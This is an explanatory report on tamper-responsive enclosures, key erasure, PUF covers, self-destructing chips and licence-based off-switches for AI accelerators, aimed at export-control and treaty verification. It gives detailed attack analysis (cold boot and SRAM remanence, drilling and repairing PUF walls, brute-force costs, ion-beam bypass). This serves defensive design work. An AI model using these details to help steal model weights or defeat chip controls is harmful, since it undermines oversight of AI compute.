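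In a **closed loop with a heat exchanger**, the coolant never leaves the enclosure. It carries heat from the chip to a set of metal plates at the wall, and water on the other side carries the heat away. The two liquids don't mix, so the wall needs no opening for either. Data centres already use such exchangers to separate the building's water from the liquid in their racks, which makes this the most practical option for a whole tray or rack. But the plates have to be thin to conduct heat well, so an attacker may try to enter through them. A pressure sensor in the inner loop could detect a hole.

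The exchanger adds a temperature difference between the water outside and the coolant inside. If that difference is 5 °C, water at 45 °C means coolant at 50 °C or more, and the operator has to accept a hotter chip, supply cooler water or reduce the power. The pump may also have to sit inside the enclosure, where technicians can't easily replace it. For a retrofit, though, an exchanger requires much less from the chip's maker than a protection die does. The thin layer is better suited to new accelerators whose designer is willing to build it in.

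### Cables that have to leave

Power and data connections also have to pass through the enclosure. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs over NVLink and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. Each connector interrupts the mesh, and the interim report warns that GPU connections may be more extensive or delicate than those of a cryptographic module. Level 3 already requires protection against probing through openings, but this is much easier to provide for a module with one small connector.

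An enclosure can't protect signals that leave it, so the data must be encrypted first. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and its PCIe traffic about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could do this with little delay. Their estimate for high-bandwidth memory is 11%, but that memory stays inside even the smallest enclosure they propose. An enclosure around a whole rack would also contain the NVLink traffic, so only the slower traffic to other racks would need protection.

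The boundary can also be used to check what goes in and out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, proposes putting verification hardware between sealed units instead of inside every chip. Inspectors would then have to trust relatively simple equipment at the boundary rather than the GPU, which could be an older model or too complicated to examine. One drawback, according to the report, is that verification needs a fairly continuous flow of information, and each new data path is another possible way in.

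Some information may leak without passing through a data cable, because a chip's power consumption varies with its work and electronics give off weak radio signals. Thiergart and colleagues call for power conditioning and shielded rack enclosures in the areas that hold a company's most capable models. A shielded metal rack might also be a good place for an anti-tamper radio, since its walls reflect radio waves and keep out interference. Without sensors, though, the rack only contains signals and won't respond when someone cuts it open.

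### Who is building them

In *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, a security bulletin about an optical attack on its older 7-Series chips, AMD treats such physical access as outside its threat model. It advises customers at higher risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, or hard coatings that obstruct access to the die. With the new Versal line, AMD itself will build part of that protection into the package and charge for it as a feature.

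Small companies are doing most of this work for AI accelerators. TamperSec is developing enclosures with sensor layers and conductive traces that are meant to keep attackers from stealing model weights or disabling rules on the chip. The engineering firm Amodo Design is also working in this area. A team listed in the PL Network directory is designing open, tamper-proof hardware that could enforce export controls or safety tests and disable itself after a violation. The team has raised philanthropic seed funding and demonstrated prototypes, including at the AI Security Forum.

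A demonstration can show that a sensor works, but an enclosure for a data centre must also remove more than a kilowatt of heat per chip, carry fast signals, run for years without false alarms and stop a skilled attacker who has spare units to practise on. There is little public evidence so far that any enclosure for AI accelerators can do all four at once. AMD's timetable also makes the flexHEG goal of large-scale use by 2027 look optimistic. AMD is a large chip maker with an existing product line, but it won't begin producing a protected chip until 2028, and that chip won't be an accelerator for frontier models.

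IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a proposal from a US think tank, calls for public backing for open research on such enclosures. A public programme could pay for testing that start-ups can't afford. An electric heater and a cheap target chip could stand in for a $30,000 accelerator in trials where attackers try to get through the enclosure wall.

### Secret designs and open ones

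Makers of physical security products have long kept their designs secret. Petrie and Aarne think this is because hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does. A well-designed cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, but a plan of a mesh shows an attacker where the lines run and where the alarm circuit sits. Without a plan, attackers have to buy several modules and take them apart, which can take a criminal a long time.

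Keeping the design secret hinders a state much less than it hinders other attackers. A state laboratory can buy the same module, X-ray it, ruin as many copies as it needs and keep the results. If every enclosure has the same layout, what the laboratory learns from the first few applies to all the others. Secrecy therefore protects best against the attackers who worry defenders least, and it leaves customers unable to tell a strong enclosure from one that no outsider has seriously tried to break. In 2024 the flexHEG interim report called it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures, and a year later Petrie and Aarne thought that they probably could, but neither judgement rests on much public testing.

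Under a treaty, no government would want to install a sealed box of secret design from a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that rival states develop the mechanisms in public, or together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification. It argues that even the United States and China might miss a flaw that outsiders would find, and recommends large prizes for anyone who finds one. Raspberry Pi's contest supports this, since it turned up four working attacks within months.

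*Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, a post on the bunnie studios blog, gives a smaller-scale example. In it, the developer of Precursor, an open hardware platform for secure mobile devices, tries to break the platform's security. Such a test tells buyers more than a lack of known attacks, which may only mean that nobody has looked. An AI accelerator would be a more valuable target, and publishing a flaw before anyone can repair the hardware could expose thousands of chips. A contest to break the enclosure should therefore come before mass production, when the maker can still change its wall.

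An open design can still include secrets if they differ between devices. A manufacturer could publish how the mesh and its sensors work but route the lines differently on each unit. The radio system gets this variation without extra effort, because small differences in parts and cables give each case its own reference signal. An attacker who has studied a hundred cases would understand the method but would still have to get a tool into the next one without changing its signal too much.

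## Erasing secrets: zeroization and enclosures that hold the key

When an enclosure's sensors detect tampering, the usual response is zeroization. NIST's glossary entry *zeroization* defines it as an action on a key or other secret after which "no information about its value can be recovered". FIPS 140-3 requires a module to zeroize all its unprotected "sensitive security parameters". That term covers public values as well as secret ones, as the security company atsec (2020) explains. A secret that the module has already encrypted can stay, because nobody can read it without the key.

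The standard also regulates how a device erases a value. According to *Tidying Up*, a blog post about memory that can be written only once, the device must overwrite the value with zeros, ones or random data. It must then treat the value as inaccessible, because the chip might otherwise keep using an all-zero key, which any attacker would guess. The device must also erase checksums, since a 32-bit checksum lets an attacker rule out all but one in four billion candidate keys. Finally, it must report that it has finished.

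Some newer enclosures derive the key from their walls, so cutting a wall destroys the key even if the device is off.

### From the alarm to the erased key

A conventional module keeps its master key in a small, battery-powered memory that loses its contents without power. When a sensor trips, a controller overwrites the key, cuts the memory's power or does both. Some chips already include part of this mechanism. Microchip's *Tamper Response* describes programmable chips with four built-in responses, which customers can also trigger from their own detector.

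The weights on a disk don't need to be erased. The disk's key is encrypted under the 256-bit (32-byte) master key, so erasing the master key can make terabytes unreadable, provided nobody has kept another copy of it. A controller that runs at 100 megahertz and writes 32 bits per cycle could overwrite the master key in 80 nanoseconds.

Plaintext in an accelerator's HBM takes much longer to erase. The shortest possible time is the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth:

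| Accelerator | HBM | Bandwidth | Time to overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | about 3 TB/s | 27 ms |
| B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 24 ms |
| Vera Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 13 ms |

Real transfers don't quite reach the rated speed, but even 30 milliseconds would be fast enough against most intruders. A needle moving at 100 millimetres a second covers 3 millimetres in that time.

Power is the harder problem. To overwrite its HBM, the accelerator needs a working clock, memory controller and power supply, and an attacker may begin by cutting the power. A B200 running at its full 1,200 watts would use about 29 joules in 24 milliseconds. A watch battery stores more energy than that but delivers it far too slowly, so the enclosure would need capacitors or a much more powerful battery. Because power may run out, the controller should erase the keys before overwriting the HBM.

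Encrypting the HBM would remove most of this difficulty. The chip could make all 288 gigabytes unreadable by erasing one key, and would then only have to clear the plaintext in the dies' own registers and caches. This is a second reason to include memory encryption. Without it, a device that loses power has to rely on the data in the HBM decaying on its own.

### Data that outlives the power

HBM is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. But most cells hold their charge much longer than the refresh interval, especially in the cold.

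In *Lest We Remember* (2008), the paper that made cold boot attacks widely known, Halderman and colleagues measured how long computer memory keeps its contents without power. At normal operating temperature, the memory they tested took from a few seconds to about half a minute to lose its contents. When they cooled the modules to about −50 °C with an upturned can of compressed air, fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. In liquid nitrogen, 0.17% changed in an hour.

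Errors at these rates barely protect a key. At a 1% error rate, a 256-bit key contains two or three wrong bits on average. A computer can try all of the roughly 2.8 million ways to choose three bits out of 256 in moments. The errors would degrade a stolen model more. At an error rate of 0.17%, about 3% of its 16-bit weights would contain a wrong bit, though further training might repair the damage.

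These old measurements don't transfer directly to HBM. Halderman and colleagues could move a memory module to another computer, while an HBM stack is fixed inside the accelerator's package and, in the current generation, has 2,048 data connections. HBM also runs hot, which makes it lose data faster once the power is cut. An attacker would more likely interrupt the power briefly and restart the accelerator with firmware that copies whatever is left. Secure boot should reject that firmware, unless the attacker disturbs the signature check. The manufacturer can also have the chip overwrite its HBM at every start before it does anything else.

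Registers, caches and battery-backed key memories use static RAM. Designers used to assume that static RAM kept its contents without power only below about −20 °C, and many security modules treated lower temperatures as a sign of attack. Skorobogatov (2002) tested this assumption in *Low Temperature Data Remanence in Static RAM* and found that some chips kept data at higher temperatures too. A module that only cuts the power may therefore leave its key readable for a while, so overwriting the key is safer.

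A more recent attack doesn't need cold. Modern processors have several separate power supplies, and Mahmod and Hicks (2022), in *SRAM Has No Chill*, kept the static RAM's supply on while they restarted the rest of the chip. They recovered the contents of caches and registers without errors on several ARM processors. An attacker who can reach an accelerator's supply pins might try the same, although chips differ in how they divide their power. This is another reason for the enclosure to surround the voltage regulators as well as the package.

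Overwriting doesn't always remove every trace either. Gutmann (2001) explained in *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* that a memory cell holding the same value for a long time ages unevenly. The properties of its transistors change slightly, and the cell may later tend to start up with the old value. A master key that stays in the same cells for five years is an obvious candidate for this effect. The controller can easily counter it by moving the key from time to time or regularly inverting its bits, so that every cell spends about half its life holding a 0 and half a 1.

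Fuses can't return to a blank state, but a chip can destroy the key they hold by setting all the remaining ones, so that every bit reads as 1. Setting fuses requires a programming voltage, possibly while someone is cutting the chip's power, and is far slower than clearing a register. If setting one fuse takes 100 microseconds and half of a 256-bit key is still unset, destroying the key takes about 13 milliseconds, as long as overwriting Vera Rubin's entire HBM. A laboratory might also be able to tell fuses set years ago from those set during the attack, and so recover the key. The H100's identity key is immutable by design, so its owner can't destroy it this way.

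### A wall that contains the key

Battery-backed memory makes these modules difficult to ship. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) report in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that manufacturers typically send them by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat or vibration in transit could set off the alarm.

Immler and colleagues wanted a device that could be stored without power, so they built a physical unclonable function (PUF) into the enclosure's wall, where random variations produce the key. The unpowered device holds only an encrypted copy of its secrets, and it derives the key from the wall when powered on.

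The wall is a flexible circuit board about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Two of its layers each contain 16 long copper electrodes, 0.1 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres apart, and the electrodes in one layer cross those in the other. Each of the 256 pairs of crossing electrodes forms a capacitor of about 50 picofarads. No two capacitors are exactly alike, because etching leaves the copper slightly rough and uneven.

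The variation is less than a thousandth of the total capacitance, so the circuit measures differences. It sends opposite signals through two neighbouring electrodes and listens on one that crosses both. The equal parts cancel, leaving

ΔC = C₁ − C₂

This gives 128 values with a standard deviation σ of about 30 femtofarads. The device divides the range of possible values into intervals of width w and notes which interval each value falls into. The unpredictability, or entropy, of one value is roughly

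H = log₂(4.13 σ / w)

With intervals of 3.4 femtofarads, that comes to 5.2 bits per value and about 665 bits for the whole cover under ideal conditions.

At the factory, the device measures the wall and encrypts its secrets with a key derived from the measurements. It also stores "helper data", which records how far each value lay from the middle of its interval, so that it can correct errors later. At every start-up it measures the wall again, corrects the errors and rebuilds the key. If someone has damaged the wall too badly, the device produces a different key and the secrets stay encrypted.

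Error correction is essential because, even at room temperature, each value lands in the wrong interval at most 0.1% of the time, which across 128 values could spoil 12% of starts. Heat makes the values drift, causing more errors. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20 and +60 °C and widened the intervals to allow for this drift. The wider intervals reduced the entropy to about 530 bits.

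The cover followed an earlier design called B-TREPID, an envelope that wraps around the whole device. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, summarise its results, which were similar:

| | B-TREPID envelope | 2019 cover |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 18.5 × 9 cm | 14 × 14 cm |
| Samples measured | 50 | 115 |
| Values per sample | 128 | 128 |
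| Maximum entropy | 560 bits | about 665 bits |
| Entropy lost to a 0.3 mm hole | 80 bits | at least 80 bits |

### Drilling through the cover

A hole 0.3 millimetres wide always cuts at least one electrode in each layer. Each electrode contributes to many of the 128 values, and Immler and colleagues calculated that such a hole would change at least 23 of them. In one test, a hole near the start of an electrode changed 127 values, and in another, a hole near the middle changed 47. The researchers had to switch off a separate check for broken electrodes to run these tests.

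Their design should also detect a 0.2-millimetre hole, which always breaks an electrode in at least one layer. Whether it detects a 0.1-millimetre hole depends on where the drill lands. Immler and colleagues thought lasers were impractical for making narrow holes through the cover because laser holes tend to be cone-shaped. Garb and colleagues later judged that lasers could make holes as narrow as tens of micrometres, but doubted that an attacker could do much through one, because the shaft of a probing needle is too thick to follow its tip through the hole.

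Repairs were more worrying. After the researchers drilled a 0.3-millimetre hole and reconnected the cut electrodes, only eight values were still wrong. By their measure, that leaves about 28 bits to guess, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. They also made a 5-millimetre hole, large enough for a probe that picks up a chip's electromagnetic signals, and repaired it with very thin copper wire. Eighteen values were still wrong, leaving about 62 bits to guess. They made this attack easier by repairing the inner layer before mounting the cover, which a real attacker couldn't do.

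The device also measures each pair's total capacitance, and this second measurement exposed both repairs. Total capacitance isn't random enough to make a key from, but it changes noticeably when someone solders a wire across a gap. However, this check only raises an alarm. An attacker who can disable the circuit that responds to the alarm, or who reads the values out and rebuilds the key on another computer, has to recover only the missing bits.

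An attacker might prefer to learn the capacitances without making a hole. Immler and colleagues X-rayed a cover and could see the copper lines clearly, but found nothing in the images that revealed the capacitances. Probing the electrodes is also difficult, because even the best probes add more than 20 femtofarads, nearly as much as the variation the attacker wants to measure. The researchers thought an attacker could plausibly use a piece cut from another cover as a patch, but they did not test this because their laser couldn't cut the material.

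### Error correction that helps the attacker

An error-correcting code works the same way whether a value changed because of temperature or because someone drilled a hole. A code strong enough to correct for temperature changes may therefore also correct some of the changes an attacker causes.

Garb and colleagues tried to solve this with an idea from 1975, the wiretap channel, in which a sender transmits to a listener over a good connection while an eavesdropper listens over a worse one. With the right code, only the listener can read the message. In the enclosure, the intact device has the good connection, disturbed only by noise and temperature. The attacker has a worse one because drilling has also destroyed part of the wall.

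Garb and colleagues simulated both connections and sorted the code's 128 positions by whether the device and the attacker could read them. Each position holds one of eight symbols, or three bits. The device couldn't read 26 positions reliably, so the code fills these with a fixed value. It could read the other 102, which hold 306 bits. The attacker could also read 22 of those 102 positions, so the code fills them with random values. The remaining 80 protect the secret. They estimated that an attacker would still have to guess 100 bits.

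In the simulation at 20 °C, the device failed to rebuild its key about once in a million starts. A fleet of 10,000 accelerators that restart daily would have three or four such failures a year. The design supports temperatures from 5 to 35 °C, which suits a bank's security module. Vera Rubin's cooling water enters at 45 °C, so an enclosure around that hardware would need a wider range or a wall kept away from the heat.

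Three years later, Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, showed that the 100-bit estimate was too high. Part of their argument is simple arithmetic. A hole destroys 23 values, and each is worth three bits:

23 × 3 = 69 bits

An attacker who has read everything else has to guess at most that much. An attacker with a large AI cluster might have 100,000 chips. If each chip tested 10 billion keys a second, together they would get through 2⁶⁹ keys in about a week and 2¹⁰⁰ in about 40 million years.

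Maringer and Hiller also worked out how many values any scheme of this kind needs. For 100 bits of security and one failure in a million starts, the minimum is 389, three times as many as the cover has. A scheme with fewer must leak information about the secret through its helper data. For the more common target of 128 bits, they calculated one number below which no code can succeed and another at which a suitable code certainly exists:

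| Share of values destroyed by a hole | Impossible below (3-bit values) | Certainly enough (2-bit values) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 850 | 2,664 |
| 18% | 459 | 1,399 |

The second row matches the damage from a 0.3-millimetre hole in the existing design. These figures assume that the attacker taps the digital signal once, through one small hole, before the device notices. Maringer and Hiller also considered an attacker who measures the wall itself perfectly but must destroy 36% of it to get the equipment in. About 1,400 values are enough against this attacker too, if the intervals are coarse. With very fine intervals, the attacker's perfect measurements become more accurate than the device's own noisy ones, and the theory no longer guarantees security at any practical size.

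The wall would therefore need about eleven times as many values. Making the wall larger would help only partly, because the same hole would then destroy a smaller share of the values. Maringer and Hiller suggest finer electrodes instead. Fitting eleven times as many crossings into the same area would require lines about 30 micrometres wide, and Immler and colleagues noted that some manufacturers could already make them 25 micrometres wide. But finer lines are more likely to have defects, and someone would still have to show that the smaller capacitors vary enough and can be measured accurately. Maringer and Hiller also proved that a code exists but didn't construct it.

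### While the device is running

A PUF wall protects a device best while the device is off. Once the device has rebuilt the key from the wall, it holds the key in ordinary memory, and an intruder no longer needs the wall to get it.

Petrie and Aarne say that rebuilding a key might take seconds, which is too slow to respond to some attacks. The 2019 cover was somewhat quicker. It measured the wall in 0.38 seconds at start-up, using repeated readings to reduce noise, and a single pass took about 0.04 seconds. A needle moving at 100 millimetres a second travels 4 millimetres during one pass, so the cover also runs a faster check for broken electrodes and erases its working secrets if that check fails. Even this enclosure therefore needs zeroization and enough stored energy to complete it, although it needs no battery while in storage. Immler and colleagues left the energy supply and data remanence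 for others to solve.

The rebuilt key also travels along wires and sits in registers, where a laboratory could read it with a laser. Using a PUF that can generate many different keys doesn't solve this because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, a device needs the same key every time to decrypt the same stored secret. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires and registers without first destroying the PUF. For an accelerator, that means protecting the back of the die, where most of the heat leaves. The 2019 cover is largely plastic and would make the chip overheat if it sat there, so it would have to go around the cooler as well.

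### A chip without its keys

Zeroization works well against a thief who wants model weights or a signing key, if it finishes in time and no copy survives. The owner still has to find out that the erasure happened. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that the owner can investigate any that stop sending it and keep a compromised one from returning to service.

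Erasing secrets does little against someone who wants computing power. If the accelerator can start without the erased keys, a smuggler can trigger the erasure on purpose and then sell the chip, and a state leaving a treaty could do the same with every accelerator it owns.

The designer can try to make the chip depend on the key by encrypting something it needs to run. If that is the firmware, one leaked copy could revive every chip, as described earlier. Secure boot wouldn't stop that copy, because it carries the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne also mention encrypting the settings that tune an accelerator. If these differ from chip to chip, stealing one set isn't enough to revive them all, but an attacker who obtains the tuning procedure can work out new settings for every chip.

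In the earlier cost example, destroying a chip at every failed attempt raised the attacker's cost for 10,000 chips from $410 million to $710 million. With zeroization alone, the cost stays near $410 million. Making the chip depend on the erased key raises it towards $710 million, but only until the firmware leaks. Neither measure damages the transistors, so a laboratory can still recover the design from them.

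## Disabling or destroying the accelerator

Permanent disablement removes computing power as well as secrets. A state that leaves a treaty with 10,000 wiped accelerators can look for a copy of the firmware to restore them, but if the chips are permanently disabled, it has to buy or make new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "tamper-proof chips" as tamper-evident chips with built-in enforcement, because breaking the enclosure destroys the chip's capabilities. It rates their feasibility as medium and gives a range of one to five years.

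Destruction also serves as a backup if erasure fails. The controller may lose power too soon, a worn memory cell may keep a trace of its old value, and no command can erase the H100's fused identity key. Suppose that erasure fails once in 100 alarms and destruction once in 20, independently. Both then fail only once in 2,000 alarms. But the same sensors normally trigger both. If the sensors miss one intrusion in ten, the attacker succeeds 10.9% of the time against erasure alone and just over 10% of the time against both, so a designer would do better to improve the sensors first.

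In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, Florentine F gives another reason: an adversary with enough time can image a chip and copy its design. This one is much weaker. Accelerators of one model share a layout, so the attacker needs only one that didn't trigger. If the response works 99.9% of the time and the attacker opens 1,000 accelerators, the chance that at least one survives is

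1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker who wants the chip's design may not have to open a protected accelerator, because a faulty chip from a repair shop, a sample from the factory or a card sold without the enclosure contains the same circuits. For a product on general sale, destruction therefore protects only what differs from chip to chip, such as the keys. It might protect the design of a chip that a company makes only for its own data centres and guards from manufacture to disposal.

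### Voltage, fuses and heat

The simplest proposal is electrical. Petrie and Aarne suggest large capacitors that charge while the accelerator runs normally and, after an alarm, discharge into critical parts of the chip. The insulating layers in a modern transistor are only a nanometre or so thick and break down at a few volts, so this takes little energy. For example, a capacitor bank of 10 millifarads at 48 volts stores

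½ × 0.01 × 48² ≈ 11.5 joules

If all that energy became heat in a die of 800 square millimetres, which weighs about 1.5 grams, the die would warm by only 11 °C. The voltage damages the die by puncturing insulation, without melting anything.

Capacitors need no change to the main die, so they suit existing accelerators. However, getting the surge to the right place is difficult. The board and package carry many small capacitors that smooth the supply, and chips have circuits at their pins that divert surges to protect against static electricity from handling. These could absorb much of the discharge. The method also leaves most of the metal wiring intact, so a laboratory could still image the design and perhaps read the fuses. Petrie and Aarne offer it as an option but give no test results.

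Their second option is to spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip and design it to work only if they hold a particular pattern. After an alarm, the chip sets the rest, which can't be undone. Petrie and Aarne call this highly effective, but it requires deep changes during design and manufacture, so it can't protect existing accelerators. It may also be slow. Setting 1,000 antifuses one after another at 100 microseconds each takes a tenth of a second, and setting a million takes 100 seconds. Setting them in large groups would be faster but needs more current. Antifuses also need a high-voltage supply, and Petrie warns in the off-switch paper that this supply may be vulnerable if it is outside the circuit that uses it. If an attacker disables the supply first, the chip can't set the antifuses.

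The nearest evidence for electrical self-destruction on a modern process comes from a much smaller circuit. *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, 2024) presents a physical unclonable function (PUF) that can destroy itself. Like Vera Rubin's dies, it is made on a 3-nanometre process. The circuit speeds up two kinds of wear that normally take years to make a chip fail. A high voltage breaks through the insulation in the transistors, and a strong current pushes metal atoms along the wires until the wires fail. Afterwards, the PUF can't produce its key again.

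The part of such a chip that destroys itself is the source of the key. An accelerator that can start without that key would go on computing, so this is closer to very thorough zeroization than to permanent disablement. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, reported that the chip could self-destruct if someone tampered with the metal case around it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* went further and presented the work as a way to make self-destructing processors.

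Petrie and Aarne also mention reactive films, thin layers on the chip's surface that release intense local heat when a small electrical pulse sets them off. They call this approach more experimental than the other two. On an accelerator, the film would have to stay stable for years beside a die that gives off more than a kilowatt, and it couldn't block heat from reaching the cooler.

### Chips that shatter

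The US military paid for much of the early research on self-destructing chips. DARPA's programme description, *Vanishing Programmable Resources*, explains that it is almost impossible for armies to track and recover every device they leave on a battlefield, so an enemy may pick some up and study them. The agency wanted electronics that performed like commercial products but physically disappeared on command. Fortune (2015) put the programme's budget at about $18 million.

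The best-known example is a shattering chip that Xerox PARC, a research centre in California, demonstrated in 2015. Its engineers put the circuit on the toughened glass used in many phone screens and treated the glass to build stress into it. A small heater then made the whole piece break. Williams reports in *Xerox PARC's new chip will self destruct in 10 seconds* that the fragments kept splitting for tens of seconds and ended up too small to reconstruct the chip. PARC intended the design for encryption keys, which need only a small, simple chip.

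A data-centre processor is made of silicon and can have 336 billion transistors, too many to print on a phone screen. KAUST's *Self-destructible electronics is a Mission Impossible no more* (2017) reports a similar objection from Hussain, who led a team at the Saudi university. He said that none of the earlier methods, including shattering glass, worked efficiently, and argued for one that works with ordinary silicon circuits. *Transience mechanisms for secured transient electronics* (Pandey, 2018), from the University of Utah, develops methods meant to be simple and cheap enough to add to off-the-shelf silicon chips. *Towards Transient Electronics through Heat Triggered Shattering of Off-the-Shelf Electronic Chips* (Pandey and Mastrangelo, 2022) continues in that direction. This work is more relevant to accelerators than PARC's, because a third party could use it without the chip maker's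 help.

DARPA built on the materials from its chip programme when it launched ICARUS, a programme for air vehicles that deliver supplies and then vanish, according to I-Connect007. Three organisations, including PARC, shared the first ICARUS contracts, worth more than $7 million in total, Air Force Magazine reported. A decade later, no company appears to sell a self-destructing processor close to the size of an AI accelerator.

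### Eight tests on an older GPU

Florentine F used a much cruder method than a special film. It tested industrial detonators, which cost about $9 each, and some other small charges on NVIDIA's P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016. Licensed specialists handled the explosives. Of the eight reported tests, four broke up the die and one only dislodged the chip. The other three left it intact, had no effect or gave an unclear result.

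The set-up changed from test to test and the failures showed which arrangements to avoid, so it would be unfair to call this a success rate of 50%. The changes also mean that the results don't show any single arrangement working twice. The talk nevertheless describes the method as reliable and "suitable for immediate deployment in secure computing environments".

The claim of reliability rests partly on the detonators' long record in oil and gas wells. That record is good evidence that they go off when they should, but oil companies don't use them to break GPUs. If a particular arrangement works in all of n tests, then with 95% confidence its true success rate is at least

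p = 0.05^(1/n)

One success in one test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 5%. At the same confidence, showing that the rate is above 95% takes 59 tests without a failure, and showing that it is above 99.9% takes about 3,000. At $9 each, 3,000 detonators cost $27,000, less than one new accelerator, and scrapped GPUs could serve as targets.

"Immediate deployment" is harder to defend. None of the tests included a tamper sensor, and Florentine F leaves the connection to a detection system and certified containment to future work. Until someone adds a sensor, the method can destroy a GPU but can't respond to tampering. The P100, with one processor die and four memory stacks, is also a simpler target than current hardware such as Vera Rubin, which has two dies and eight stacks.

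The tests still show that a part costing about $9, or 0.03% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator, can reduce a GPU's die to powder without NVIDIA's cooperation. A crack travels through silicon at a few kilometres a second, so it can cross a die 30 millimetres wide in roughly 10 to 15 microseconds. None of the other proposals comes with published tests on a data-centre GPU.

| Method | What does the damage | Likely speed after the alarm | Chip maker's help | Evidence |
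|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | High voltage punctures insulation | Under a millisecond | Not needed | Proposal |
| Antifuses across the die | Permanent connections where there should be none | From a tenth of a second to minutes | Essential | Related self-destructing key circuit at 3 nanometres |
| Reactive film | Local heat | Probably milliseconds | Useful, perhaps not essential | Experimental |
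| Small explosive charge | Mechanical shock | Under a millisecond | Not needed | Eight tests on a P100, four of which broke up the die |

### Which parts, and how small the pieces

To deny someone computing power, the response has to disable the processor dies. On Vera Rubin that means both dies, since a good laboratory might get a surviving one to work. Damaging one corner of a die may not be enough, because chip makers routinely sell large GPUs with a few faulty cores switched off, and an attacker who could change that setting might switch off the damaged cores too. Cracks across the whole die, or damage to a circuit that every core needs, are more reliable. Destroying only the HBM would stop most thieves from using the accelerator, but a state with its own packaging plant might mount the dies beside new memory.

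Secrets are also stored outside the GPU's package. Network cards may hold keys for encrypted links, and the CPU's memory holds the key it shares with the GPU. The H100 also has a device called the CEC, which checks the GPU's firmware memory before letting the GPU start, according to an NVIDIA product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024). If a chip like this holds a secret, destroying only the GPU's package leaves that secret intact.

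The order also matters, because a shock that comes first may cut off the controller before it has erased anything. Overwriting a short key takes well under a microsecond, so the device can do that before it breaks the die. Overwriting Vera Rubin's HBM takes at least 13 milliseconds, which gives the attacker time to prevent the destruction, so it is probably better not to wait for that. Once the dies are in pieces, nobody can restart the accelerator to copy what remains in the HBM, and connecting new equipment to thousands of tiny contacts before the data fades would be extremely difficult.

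Keys in fuses don't fade, so fragment size matters. If one fuse cell covers a square micrometre, a 256-bit key fits into a square 16 micrometres wide. A fragment a tenth of a millimetre across, the size of a grain of fine sand, could carry the whole key. A die of 800 square millimetres would make about 80,000 such fragments. Finding the right one would be tedious, but an attacker who has the layout knows what to look for, and image-recognition software could do much of the searching. The IOActive team read antifuses from an image of the contacts above them. The same method might work on a fragment if those layers are still in place.

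Florentine F writes that pulverising the die makes analysis difficult, and Williams calls reconstruction of PARC's chip impossible, but neither describes anyone trying to read the pieces. A contest like Raspberry Pi's could test this. The organisers could store random keys in a batch of old accelerators, destroy the chips, and give outside laboratories the fragments, the layout and a reward for correct bits. Recovering 128 bits of a 256-bit key would leave 128 to guess, which is infeasible, but recovering 200 would leave only 56, and a modest cluster can try every combination of those. The test would need many chips, because no two break in the same way.

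Designers can make the fragments less useful by splitting the key into random shares and storing them far apart. The attacker then has to find and read every share. If each share has a 50% chance of surviving in readable form, the chance that all 20 shares of a key survive is about one in a million. But an attacker can keep the powder and wait for better microscopes, so destruction is a poor substitute for erasure when the data can be erased.

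### A switch that needs no sensor

Unlike the methods described so far, the embedded off-switches that Petrie proposed in 2025 don't depend on an alarm. The accelerator stops by itself unless someone keeps authorising it to run. Petrie chose this approach because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

Thousands of small circuits on the die, called "security blocks", each follow the same steps:

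1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever grants authorisation.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring and, if it is genuine, raises the allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing a small job that the chip depends on, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right place.

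A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and the random number generator needs as few as 70 transistors, so a whole block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors and 0.12% to Vera Rubin's 336 billion. The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵.

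Petrie considers the likely attacks. An owner might write software that uses only circuits without a block, so auditors would have to check that every path through the chip passes several blocks. Inspectors would take apart and image a sample of chips to catch any back door added at the factory. Destroying every copy of the authoriser's private key would disable the chips for good, so the authoriser needs backups in several places.

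An ion beam could bypass the blocks one at a time, at the high cost per chip estimated earlier. Petrie adds that the smallest features on processes below 7 nanometres are finer than common ion-beam tools can resolve. He proposes placing the security transistors beside the ones they control, so that a slip by the attacker breaks the chip. This helps only if the attacker has to work at that scale. Wires in the upper metal layers are much wider, and a signal that many blocks share there would be an obvious target.

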